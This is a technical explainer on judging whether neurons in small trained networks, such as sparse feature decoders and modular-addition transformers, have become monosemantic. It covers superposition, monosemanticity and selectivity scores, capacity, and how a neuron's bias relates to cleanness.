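# How to tell whether neurons in a small trained network have converged to clean features

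## What it means for a neuron to have converged to a feature

An artificial neural network is made up of neurons, small arithmetic units that each take in a list of numbers and output a single number. Training gradually adjusts the neurons' settings until the network's output is close to the desired one. After training, some neurons respond only to one recognizable property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Others respond to several unrelated properties, respond weakly and vaguely, or never respond at all. The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because a neuron usually needs to have a single meaning to be useful in an explanation.

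Researchers sometimes say that a neuron has converged to a clean feature. The phrase combines claims about what the neuron responds to, whether it has stopped changing, and whether it matters to the output. All three depend on the computation the neuron performs.

### One neuron and its threshold

The neurons in what follows are mostly ReLU neurons (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit"). Such a neuron computes

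h = max(0, w·x + b)

The input x and the weights w are lists of numbers of the same length. Their dot product, w·x, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Adding a constant, the bias b, gives the pre-activation, w·x + b. The ReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. The neuron fires, or is active, when its output h is above zero.

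For a neuron with two inputs, every possible input is a point in a plane, and the weights are an arrow from the origin. The pre-activation grows as the point moves in the direction of the arrow and stays the same as it moves at right angles to it. A straight line perpendicular to the arrow, where w·x + b = 0, therefore separates the inputs that make the neuron fire from those that do not. When the bias is negative, this line is at a distance of −b/‖w‖ from the origin, where ‖w‖ is the length of the arrow. This is how far an input must go in the direction of the weights before the neuron starts to fire, and it depends on the size of the bias relative to the length of the weights. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface of higher dimension, but the same relationships hold.

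Suppose a neuron has the weight vector w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two unrelated properties, each between 0 and 1. The table gives the neuron's output at three values of the bias.

| Bias | x₁ alone at full strength | x₂ alone at full strength | Both at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| −0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

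The weights are the same in every row. With no bias, the neuron responds to both properties. With a bias of −0.7 it responds only to x₂, and with a bias of −1.5 no input can make it fire. A feature's firing threshold t is the strength at which it begins to make the neuron fire when presented alone. At a bias of −0.7, the threshold is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for x₂ and about 1.17 for x₁, which x₁ can never reach.

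However, a neuron that responds to only one property when each is present alone can still be affected by another when both are present. In the middle row, x₂ at half strength doesn't activate the neuron by itself, because 0.4 − 0.7 is negative. Adding x₁ at full strength raises the pre-activation to 0.3, so the neuron fires.

### Features, shared neurons and superposition

Here, a feature is a property of the input that is useful for the task. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and committed to none of them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the concept as somewhat fuzzy but identifies a clear case. If the properties are independent random quantities that do not interact in the process that generates the data, a neuron that combines several of them is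 mixed under any reasonable definition.

A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron that activates for both cats and cars.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. If each feature has its own direction in the layer's activation space, some of these directions must overlap, because a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

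*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature, f₁ or f₂, is either 0 or 1, and the network stores only h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU reads f₁ as max(0, h), and another reads f₂ as max(0, −h). Both readings are exact as long as at most one feature is present. When both are present, h is zero, so both readings are wrongly zero. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², which is very small when features are rare. The total expected error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

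A neuron can be polysemantic without its features being in superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in two dimensions. If each feature has its own axis and we rotate both features by 45 degrees, each axis then carries a mixture of the two. The feature directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition, and rotating back recovers both features. This example concerns values before a ReLU, which would discard the negative ones. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that mixed neurons can also arise by accident in training, even when there are ample neurons for all the features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the layer has too few neurons for its features.

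The rotation also shows why the activation function matters. In a layer without one, we can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behaviour, so no axis is special. A ReLU breaks that symmetry because it acts on each axis separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out in some such way. It makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to only for these axes.

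### Two tasks with known answers

Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model. Researchers estimate them from the activations or the weights, and the estimates are hard to check. Shi and colleagues cite work in which feature directions that had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If a test classifies a neuron in such a model as clean, researchers can't check the result against known features. They can do this in a small network trained on an artificial task, because the experimenter made the features or can derive the solution on paper. Small networks are less realistic, though, and Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

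The sparse feature decoder comes from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022). Each sample starts as a list f of 512 feature strengths. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, so a sample contains eight on average, and the strength of a present feature is uniform between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list into 64 numbers, x = P·f. The network receives only x and must reconstruct f, using 1,024 ReLU neurons, each with its own bias, followed by a linear layer with 512 outputs. Training minimizes the squared difference between those outputs and f. Every batch uses fresh samples, so there is no fixed training set to memorize.

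A clean neuron is hard to achieve in this set-up because the features interfere with one another. Feature j reaches a neuron through the j-th column of P, a direction in 64 dimensions. A neuron devoted to feature 7 would ideally have weights at right angles to the other 511 columns, but those columns span all 64 dimensions. Only all-zero weights are at right angles to every one of them, so some interference is unavoidable. If the columns have length 1, two random ones typically overlap by about 1/8. Careful placement would not help much, since the Welch bound (a general limit on how far apart many directions can be) puts the largest overlap among 512 directions in 64 dimensions at no less than about 0.117. For a neuron whose weights point along its own feature's column, a rough calculation gives interference with a typical size of 0.2, while the feature itself has an average strength of 0.5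 when present. The weights cannot remove this interference, so only a threshold can keep it from making the neuron fire.

Neurons in trained networks can converge to clean features. In one model, Jermyn and colleagues found that 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were close to monosemantic. The neurons were mostly clean or nearly so even though the features were in superposition in the layer's 64 inputs. Other models, which differed only in learning rate (the size of the training steps), reached the same loss, or error, with far fewer monosemantic neurons, so the loss alone does not show whether neurons have converged to clean features.

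The other task is modular addition, (a + b) mod p, which is addition on a clock with p hours. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models, on this task. The network had 512 ReLU neurons and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Generalization that arrives long after a network has memorized its training data is called grokking.

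The known solution consists of waves, which we can find with the Fourier transform. The transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers, such as the weights that connect a neuron to each possible value of a, as a sum of cosine waves, and gives the height and shift of each wave. Each wave completes a whole number k of cycles over the list, and k is called its frequency. If the list is itself a single wave, the transform has one tall entry, at that wave's frequency, whereas a list of random numbers gives entries across the whole range of frequencies.

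Waves suit the task because they return to their starting point after 113 steps, exactly as the clock does. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve it:

1. A neuron with frequency k has the weight cos(2πka/p + φ₁) for the number a and cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) for the number b, where φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts. Its pre-activation is the sum of the two.
2. The neuron squares this sum. Among the terms that result is cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂), in which a and b appear only through their sum.
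3. The outgoing weight to each candidate answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying the two gives a term proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which peaks at the correct c for every k.
4. Over many neurons the peaks add up at the correct answer, and the leftover terms, with their scattered shifts, nearly cancel.

Gromov's network squares its pre-activations instead of applying ReLU, and it has no biases. The same weights work with ReLU, but the network then needs more neurons to reach full accuracy. Gradient descent finds approximately this solution in his network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed also relies on waves, at just five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

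In modular addition, a feature is a frequency, and a clean neuron's weights follow a single wave. Such a neuron behaves very differently from a clean neuron in the decoder. Without a bias, a perfectly clean ReLU neuron of this kind would fire on about half of its inputs, because a sum of two cosines is positive for about half of all pairs. A score based on presenting each feature alone suits the decoder, but modular addition needs measures based on the Fourier transform.

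### Clean, settled, used

The claim that a neuron has converged to a clean feature combines three claims: the neuron is clean, meaning it responds to one feature; it is settled, meaning further training no longer changes it; and it is used, meaning the network's output depends on it. Establishing one does not establish the others, because cleanness concerns the neuron at one moment, settling concerns its history, and use concerns the layers after it. Shi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their scale of claims about features, where finding a feature's direction requires different evidence from showing that the network relies on it.

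A neuron can settle during training and remain polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues trained their decoders well past the point at which the loss stopped falling. In a group of runs that began with negative biases, every final model still had 65 polysemantic neurons, whatever the learning rate. Together, these neurons improved the estimate by adding a small, nearly proportional amount to each feature's output, and their number rose with the width of the input (33 neurons for 32 dimensions, 130 for 128). The only evidence that they had settled is indirect: the loss was flat and the same count recurred from run to run. Still, more training seems unlikely to have made them clean.

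A neuron can also respond to a single feature while it is still changing. Suppose a neuron has the weights (0, 0.5) and the bias −0.1, and later the weights (0, 1) and the bias −0.4. It responds only to x₂ both times, but its threshold has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. It would pass a test of cleanness both times, and the test would not detect the change. Something similar happens in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found that the wave mechanism had formed by about epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They found that the sum of squared weights then fell sharply until about epoch 14,000, as weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed what remained of the memorized answers. Their measurement covers the whole network, so it does not show how any single clean neuron changed.

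A neuron can track its feature perfectly and still have no effect on the network if its outgoing weights are zero. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues has a similar case, though it involves a frequency rather than a neuron. Six frequencies stand out in its embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector, but the later layers make significant use of only five. When the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output one at a time, only removing one of those five did any damage, and the damage was serious. Anyone who looked only at the embedding would have counted the sixth frequency as part of the mechanism.

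In the decoder trained with the highest learning rate from negative biases, Jermyn and colleagues found neurons with large negative biases that rarely fired, even with several features present, and that appeared to play no part. A neuron that never fires is neither clean nor polysemantic, since it has no response to classify. It may look settled only because a ReLU neuron that does not fire receives no gradient, the signal by which the error corrects the weights. Neurons that are silent early in training can still learn features. Every neuron in the same runs began silent, and training would have stalled if weight decay had not slowly raised the biases until inputs could activate the neurons. Many of them later became monosemantic.

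## Scoring a neuron against known features

Whoever builds a sparse feature decoder knows all 512 of its features and can test a neuron by switching them on one at a time. Jermyn and colleagues tested every neuron in their decoders this way:

1. For feature j, take the list F_j, in which entry j is 1 and the other 511 entries are 0. Multiplying it by P gives the network's input, which is simply the j-th column of P.
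2. Record the response of all 1,024 neurons. After 512 such inputs, the responses fill a table with one row per neuron and one column per feature.
3. Give each neuron a score for how far one feature dominates its row, and sort the rows by that score.
4. Sort the columns by the neuron that each feature activates most strongly, and plot the table as an image.

The test needs no sampled data, and repeating it on the same network gives the same table. In the sorted image, a clean neuron's row has a single mark, while a polysemantic neuron's row has marks in many columns. Many clean neurons form a line. When Jermyn and colleagues plotted decoders for different learning rates, the low rates gave many rows of scattered marks and the higher rates gave clean lines.

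If the features feed straight into the neurons, the weights can replace the response table. Elhage and colleagues did this for networks with ten features and five neurons. They drew each neuron's weights as a stack of blocks, so a polysemantic neuron has more than one block. The decoder's weights are harder to read because they connect each neuron to 64 mixed inputs. We would have to multiply them by P first, and the result would still leave out the bias and the ReLU.

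### The monosemanticity score

The score that Jermyn and colleagues used to sort the rows is

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j)))

where h_i(F_j) is the response of neuron i to feature j alone. The numerator is the neuron's strongest response, and the sum in the denominator adds up its responses to all the features. Suppose a neuron has a bias of zero and responds to four features with 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and to nothing else. Its score is 1/1.6 = 0.625. (A negative bias would weaken or remove the smaller responses and raise the score, as the next section explains.)

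A neuron that responds to only one feature has r = 1, and one that responds equally to n features has r = 1/n. With 512 features, the lowest score for a ReLU neuron that responds at all is therefore about 0.002. Values in between are harder to interpret, because different response patterns can give the same score. A neuron with responses of 1.0 and 0.6 scores 0.625, and so does one with a response of 1.0 and sixty responses of 0.01. Most people would call the first a two-feature neuron and the second a one-feature neuron with some noise, so it helps to look at the neuron's row of responses before drawing conclusions from an intermediate score.

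The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰. It makes the score 0, rather than an undefined 0/0, for a neuron that never responds. The max(0, ·) in the sum matters for activation functions such as GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output is slightly negative for some inputs. Without it, those negative values would cancel part of the sum and raise the score. It has no effect for a ReLU neuron, whose output is never negative.

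Jermyn and colleagues had to change the formula for another of their tasks, in which the network recovers the absolute value of each feature. Each feature's strength in this task is the difference between two random strengths, so it can be negative, and some neurons learned to fire for negative strengths. The original formula would give a score of 0 to a neuron that fires only when feature 7 is at −1, because that neuron never responds to F₇. The researchers therefore replaced h_i(F_j) with h_i(F_j) + h_i(−F_j), which raises this neuron's score to 1. The change also corrects scores that would otherwise be too high. A neuron that fires equally for feature 7 at +1 and feature 12 at −1 would score 1 under the original formula, but it scores 0.5 under the new one.

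### The cut-off, and what it counts

Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999. This is strict, because the neuron's responses to all other features must total no more than about a thousandth of its strongest response. They also say the exact cut-off is arbitrary and r is a rough measure.

The choice of cut-off is less of a concern because the scores in a decoder with 1,024 neurons had a sharp spike at r = 1. Neurons can reach this score because a ReLU's output is exactly zero below its threshold, so a neuron can not respond at all to 511 features. Moving the cut-off a little would affect only neurons just below the spike. In the decoder with the highest learning rate, for example, the nearly monosemantic neurons for four of the features scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

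In that decoder, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron and five had two, so 513 of the 1,024 neurons passed. About 99% of the features had a clean neuron, but only about 50% of the neurons were clean. The share of clean neurons depends heavily on the width of the layer. Even a 1,024-neuron decoder with exactly one clean neuron per feature would score only 50%.

Jermyn and colleagues found that wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when there were as many neurons as features. They suspected that longer training would have raised the share in the widest layers, so part of the decline may come from stopping too early. A percentage of clean neurons therefore means little without the number of neurons and the number of features.

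### What a perfect score leaves open

Each test input contains one feature at full strength, whereas a training sample contains eight features on average. At the decoder's settings, only about one training sample in 390 contains exactly one feature. The score therefore describes the neuron's behaviour on inputs that were rare in training, and its behaviour on typical inputs can differ.

The neuron from the previous section with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a bias of −0.7 has r = 1, even though x₁ can help it fire. A feature can also suppress a neuron without affecting r. If a neuron has no bias and weights of 0.7 for one feature and −0.7 for another, the ReLU sets its response to the second feature to zero. The score is again 1, but the neuron outputs zero whenever both features are present at equal strength.

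Some neurons respond only to combinations of features. A neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.6 and a bias of −0.7 stays silent for either feature alone and responds with 0.5 when both are at full strength. In the single-feature test it scores r = 0, the same as a neuron that never fires, so a score of 0 shows only that a neuron stayed silent during the test, not that it is dead. To find out whether such a neuron ever fires, we have to present several features at once, as Jermyn and colleagues did with the neurons that had large negative biases.

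A perfect score also doesn't mean that a neuron fires whenever its feature is present. In one of the decoders, the monosemantic neurons began to respond only when their feature's strength reached about 0.4. Strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, so a neuron with this threshold would miss about 40% of its feature's appearances if the feature always came alone. Its score would still be 1. The threshold is sensible, because a small apparent strength is more likely to be interference than a real feature.

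For the five features with two clean neurons, r cannot distinguish duplicates from neurons that do different jobs. In decoders where they examined such pairs, Jermyn and colleagues found that the two neurons did different jobs. A single ReLU neuron can bend the output only once as the feature gets stronger, but a pair can bend it twice. With a pair, the output stays near zero up to a strength of about 0.4, rises steeply until about 0.8, and then follows the true strength closely. The extra bend gives a better estimate of strong features. Both neurons respond only to that feature, so r is 1 for each of them.

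The score also doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's responses. If we multiply a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number, every response is multiplied by that number and r stays the same. A neuron whose only response is 10⁻⁶ scores 0.9999 and passes the test, although it will contribute almost nothing unless its outgoing weights are enormous. Listing each neuron's strongest response next to its score would reveal such neurons.

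### Scores for features

Other scores start from the feature and measure how much room it has in a layer. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here W is the matrix that maps features to the layer, W_i is its column for feature i, and Ŵ_i is that column scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖W_i‖². The other terms measure how strongly the other features project onto feature i's direction. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, D_i = 1, meaning it has a dimension to itself. If two features of equal length point in opposite directions, each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature that the network has not learned has a dimensionality of 0.

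Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features. The networks learned only some of the features, and the dimensionalities of those features clustered at particular fractions. There were clusters at 2/3, the dimensionality of each of three features arranged as a triangle in a plane, and at 2/5, the value for five features arranged as a pentagon. Other clusters matched solid shapes such as the tetrahedron (3/4). A feature's dimensionality therefore gives information about how it shares space with other features.

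*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* uses the same quantity under the name of capacity and writes it as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ‖W_i‖² gives this formula. Capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features sum to at most the number of dimensions. Capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature's true strength and the strength we read back from the layer by projecting onto W_i.

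Neither formula changes if we rotate the whole layer, so neither depends on whether the features line up with the neurons. The two features rotated by 45 degrees in the previous section both have a capacity of 1. But with ReLU neurons and no biases, one neuron responds equally to both features (r = 0.5). The second neuron responds to only one feature (r = 1), and the other feature suppresses it, as in the earlier example.

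The scores can differ widely for a decoder. All 512 features pass through 64 inputs, so their capacities before the ReLU add up to at most 64, an average of at most 1/8. This limit holds even for the decoder in which 503 features each have exactly one monosemantic neuron. Low capacity is a sign of superposition in the inputs, and it doesn't account for the neurons' thresholds, which are applied later.

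With known features, we can also compare a neuron's weights directly with each feature's direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, built a feature recovery rate on it. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to break a language model's activations down into features, but they also test them on synthetic data where they know the n true directions v_i. The rate is

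FRR = (1/n) · (number of features i for which some neuron m has |w_m·v_i| / (‖w_m‖ ‖v_i‖) ≥ τ)

A feature counts as recovered if at least one neuron's weights align with its direction closely enough to meet the threshold τ. A rough calculation suggests that, in 64 dimensions, the best match for a typical feature among 1,024 random neurons would have a similarity of about 0.4, so setting τ near that level would count features as recovered before any training.

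The rate measures coverage of the features, so it can reach 100% even when most of the neurons match nothing. The share of neurons with r above 0.999 is a different measure. Because the rate uses the absolute value of w_m·v_i, it also counts a neuron pointing directly away from a feature as a match, even though a ReLU neuron with a negative bias would never fire for that feature alone.

Cosine similarity measures only the direction of a neuron's weights, but whether the neuron responds to one feature alone also depends on its threshold. Suppose a decoder neuron has zero bias and its weights lie exactly along its feature's column, so their cosine similarity is 1. About half of the other 511 columns overlap positively with that column, typically by around 0.1. The neuron's responses to those features add up to about 25 times its response to its own feature, so r ≈ 0.04.

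### Class selectivity in image networks

Researchers were scoring single neurons in image classifiers before they had toy models with known features. They used the classes of the images, such as "goldfinch" or "lamp", in place of features. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

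The class selectivity index is based on a neuron's average activity over all test images of each class. The highest of these averages is μ_max, and μ_rest is the mean activity over all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class.

The index resembles r, but it compares the strongest response with the mean of the rest instead of dividing by the sum of the responses. This makes a large difference when there are hundreds of features. The table shows both scores for four imaginary neurons and a list of 512 features, with the response to each feature used in place of a class average.

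| Responses to the 512 features | r | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to one feature, 0 to the rest | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 to two features, 0 to the rest | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 1.0 to one feature, 0.1 to each of the rest | 0.019 | 0.818 |
| 1.0 to every feature | 0.002 | 0 |

When the list of known features is long, a neuron that responds equally to two unrelated features gets an almost perfect index, even though it is a textbook case of polysemanticity. A high index on such a list therefore does not mean that a neuron responds to only one feature.

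Morcos and colleagues pointed out another weakness of the selectivity index, which is that a neuron with a little information about every class scores low. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activity reveals about the class, regardless of which classes it distinguishes. Training networks with batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's activations, lowered selectivity but raised mutual information.

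Later work has kept the index, sometimes with changes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) repeats the caveat about neurons with information on many classes. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the highest class average with the mean over all classes, including that one, and divides by |μ_max| + |μ| + ε, with ε = 10⁻⁶. Here ε has the same purpose as δ in r, and the absolute values keep negative activations from shrinking the denominator. But including the top class in the mean lowers the maximum score. With ten classes, a neuron that is active for only one of them scores about 0.82, so scores from this version are not comparable with those from the original.

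In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) scored the same neurons in several ways to see how much the choice of measure matters. They recorded the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, on 721,536 images that it had classified correctly. Besides the selectivity index, they computed two other continuous measures. Precision is the share of the 100 most activating images that belong to a single class. Top-class selectivity is the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from any other class. The table gives the averages for the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the next two layers.

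| Measure | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |

The typical neuron in fc7 is highly selective by the index but hardly selective by top-class selectivity. Gale and colleagues also looked for neurons that separate one class perfectly from all the others and found none in these layers.

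Individual neurons show where the disagreement comes from. One neuron in fc6 had a precision of 95% for Monarch butterflies, well above the 75% at which earlier researchers had called a neuron an object detector. Yet its most common response to Monarch butterflies was zero, which accounted for 5.8% of the images. A neuron in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. We should expect such similar scores from the two-feature row in the table of imaginary neurons, because when there are many classes, one more strong response barely changes the mean of the rest.

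Gale and colleagues also constructed cases in which the index fails in the other direction. In one, a neuron is highly active for all ten classes but slightly more active for one, so every image of that class activates it more than any other image does. The index is only 0.06, and I estimate from their numbers that r would be about 0.11.

A low score is defensible here because the neuron fires for every input, but a later layer with a suitable threshold could still identify the class without error.

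A follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), added more measures to the comparison on AlexNet, and the estimates again diverged. *Selective Is Selective, or Not* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four established criteria for face-selective neurons in a network trained to recognize both faces and objects. One criterion, which requires a neuron to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images, selected up to 20% of the neurons in a layer. The other three, which rely on statistical tests or on a standardized difference, each selected at most 3%. When the researchers pooled the neurons that share a convolutional filter, the standardized difference selected the most instead, up to 35% of the filters. The criteria agreed with one another better in a trained network than in an untrained one, at least from the middle layers onward.

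No one seems to have made this kind of comparison for r by applying several scores to the same decoder neurons. The results from image networks are still a reason to name the score whenever we call a neuron clean, and to check a second score that could give a different result.

### Features missing from the list

Image classes are a poor substitute for a list of features, because a neuron may respond to fur or curved edges, which many classes share. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for features. The same problem would affect r in any network whose features we do not fully know.

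Leaving a feature off the list can raise or lower r. The example neuron with responses of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a score of 0.625. If the list omitted the last three features, the score would rise to 1. If it omitted only the first, the score would fall to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The score also depends on how finely the list divides the world. A neuron that responds equally to all dogs scores 1 if the list has a single entry for dogs, but 0.1 if it has ten separate breeds instead.

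In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) score neurons without a list of known features. They take the five images that activate a neuron most and compute their average similarity to one another. If the images have something in common, the neuron probably has an identifiable feature. To check their similarity measure, which relies on an image network, they compared its choices with human judgments about which images would activate a neuron. Agreement reached 0.71 in the earlier layers of the network they studied, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

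The method requires choosing a similarity measure instead of a list of features. Klindt and colleagues tried colour, visual structure and class label, and a neuron that looks coherent by one of these may not look coherent by another. The method also uses only a neuron's strongest responses. The Monarch butterfly neuron would probably score well, because nearly all of its top images show the same species and its weaker responses to other Monarchs would not count.

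## Reading a neuron's bias

A neuron's bias is a single stored number that we can read directly, whereas scoring a neuron requires a list of features, or at least a set of images and a way to compare them. Jermyn and colleagues found in 2022 that, in the sparse feature decoder, the sign of the bias was a good guide to whether a neuron was clean. This finding should be interpreted with some care, because the bias also affects r directly and its size means little unless we also know the size of the weights.

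### The sign of the bias

Jermyn and colleagues took decoders whose biases had started near zero, sorted each decoder's neurons by r and plotted the biases in that order. The neurons with the highest r had moderately negative biases, and those with the lowest r had moderately positive ones. A group in between had small biases and small weights, and contributed little to the output. The researchers do not know what these neurons are for.

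Decoders trained with higher learning rates had more monosemantic neurons and a more negative average bias. The same was true when some features were much more common than others, and in the task of recovering absolute values. The average bias is less informative than the individual biases, though. For example, a decoder with half its biases at −0.3 and half at +0.3 has the same average as one whose biases are all zero.

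Decoders that started with biases of about −1 contained the same groups, and the one with the highest learning rate also had the neurons that had large negative biases and almost never fired. A neuron with a negative bias may therefore be either clean or unused.

| Final bias | Response to single features | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately negative | One feature | Detects its feature and ignores interference |
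| Near zero, with small weights | Between the groups above and below | Unknown |
| Moderately positive | Most features | A linear correction in the cleanest decoders, unknown in the others |
| Strongly negative (one decoder only) | Hardly any | None |

### Why a clean neuron needs a threshold

Suppose a decoder neuron's weights point along its own feature's column, and the column has length 1. Before we add the bias, the neuron's weighted input is the feature's true strength plus interference from other features. We call this sum the apparent strength. An apparent strength of 0.2 could come from a weak feature, but since each feature is absent from 63 samples out of 64, it is much more likely to be interference.

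Training minimizes the squared error, so the best output is the average true strength over all the samples that look the same to the network. This average is close to zero when the apparent strength is small, because nearly all of those samples lack the feature. When the apparent strength is large, most of them contain the feature, and the average is only slightly below the apparent strength. A neuron with a negative bias roughly matches this curve, because its output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises steadily.

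If this explanation is right, the threshold should fall when there is less interference. Jermyn and colleagues compared decoders trained at feature frequencies of 1/64 and 1/256. The monosemantic neurons began to respond at a feature strength of about 0.4 in the first decoder and about 0.3 in the second. The second decoder's outputs for strong features were also closer to the true strengths.

Lowering the feature frequency from 1/64 to 1/256 has two opposing effects on how believable a signal is. Each sample contains fewer other features, so the typical interference falls from about 0.2 to about 0.1. But the neuron's own feature is also four times rarer, which makes any given signal less likely to be real. A rough calculation suggests that the first effect is stronger. An apparent strength of 0.4 comes from a real feature about 5% of the time at 1/64 and more than 10% of the time at 1/256.

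The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two decoders also had a tenfold difference in how fast weight decay pulled their biases towards zero in the first half of training. The thresholds come from graphs of a handful of features. The direction of the change fits the explanation, but the frequency may not account for all of it.

### Two neurons for one feature

The same reasoning explains why a few features have two monosemantic neurons, which together follow the best output more closely than one neuron can. For a feature of strength s, a simplified version of their combined output at a frequency of 1/64 is

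output = 2·max(0, s − 0.4) − max(0, s − 0.8)

The first neuron starts to fire at a strength of 0.4 and has a positive outgoing weight. The second starts at 0.8 and has a negative outgoing weight, which reduces the output's slope from 2 to 1. The output is 0 at a strength of 0.4, 0.8 at 0.8, and 1 at full strength. A single neuron that started at 0.4 and brought the output to 1 at full strength would give only 0.67 at 0.8.

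Removing either neuron would make the estimate worse. Without the second, the output at full strength would be 1.2 instead of 1. Without the first, the output would be zero up to 0.8 and negative above that. We can therefore distinguish the two neurons by their thresholds, but not by r. In the decoder trained at a frequency of 1/256, the second bend was at about 0.6 instead of 0.8, as we would expect with less interference.

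### The neurons with positive biases

In the decoders that started from negative biases, the 65 polysemantic neurons were the ones with positive biases. To count polysemantic neurons in the decoders with 32 and 128 inputs, Jermyn and colleagues included every neuron with a bias above 0.05, without using r. The counts therefore measure the size of the group but don't add evidence that positive biases go with polysemantic neurons. That evidence comes from the plots sorted by r.

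To find out what the group does, the researchers treated it as a separate network:

1. They multiplied the projection matrix P by the weights leading into the positive-bias neurons, and the result by the weights leading out of them. This gives a 512-by-512 matrix of how strongly each feature would affect each output if the ReLUs did nothing.
2. They computed the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a list of numbers along its main directions.
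3. The singular values were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03.

The identity matrix, which returns every list unchanged, has singular values that all equal 1. The decoder matrix is close to a low-rank copy of the identity. It preserves the part of the feature list that fits into 64 dimensions and discards the rest. It cannot preserve more because the network has only 64 inputs.

A perfect copy of this kind adds, on average, 64/512 = 0.125 of each feature's strength to that feature's own output. The actual neurons behave much the same way. When the researchers presented features one at a time, the group's contribution started near zero and rose in an almost straight line, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16 for most features. The addition is useful because a weak signal has some chance of being real, so the best output is slightly above zero even where the monosemantic neurons are inactive.

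The positive biases keep the pre-activations above zero, where the ReLUs don't change them. Suppose a neuron's weighted input ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. With no bias, the ReLU would set the negative half to zero. With a bias of 0.4, the pre-activation ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, so the neuron is linear. The bias also adds a constant 0.4 to the neuron's output, which would distort the estimates if it reached them. In the trained decoder, the outgoing weights almost cancel these constants, leaving less than 0.005 in total.

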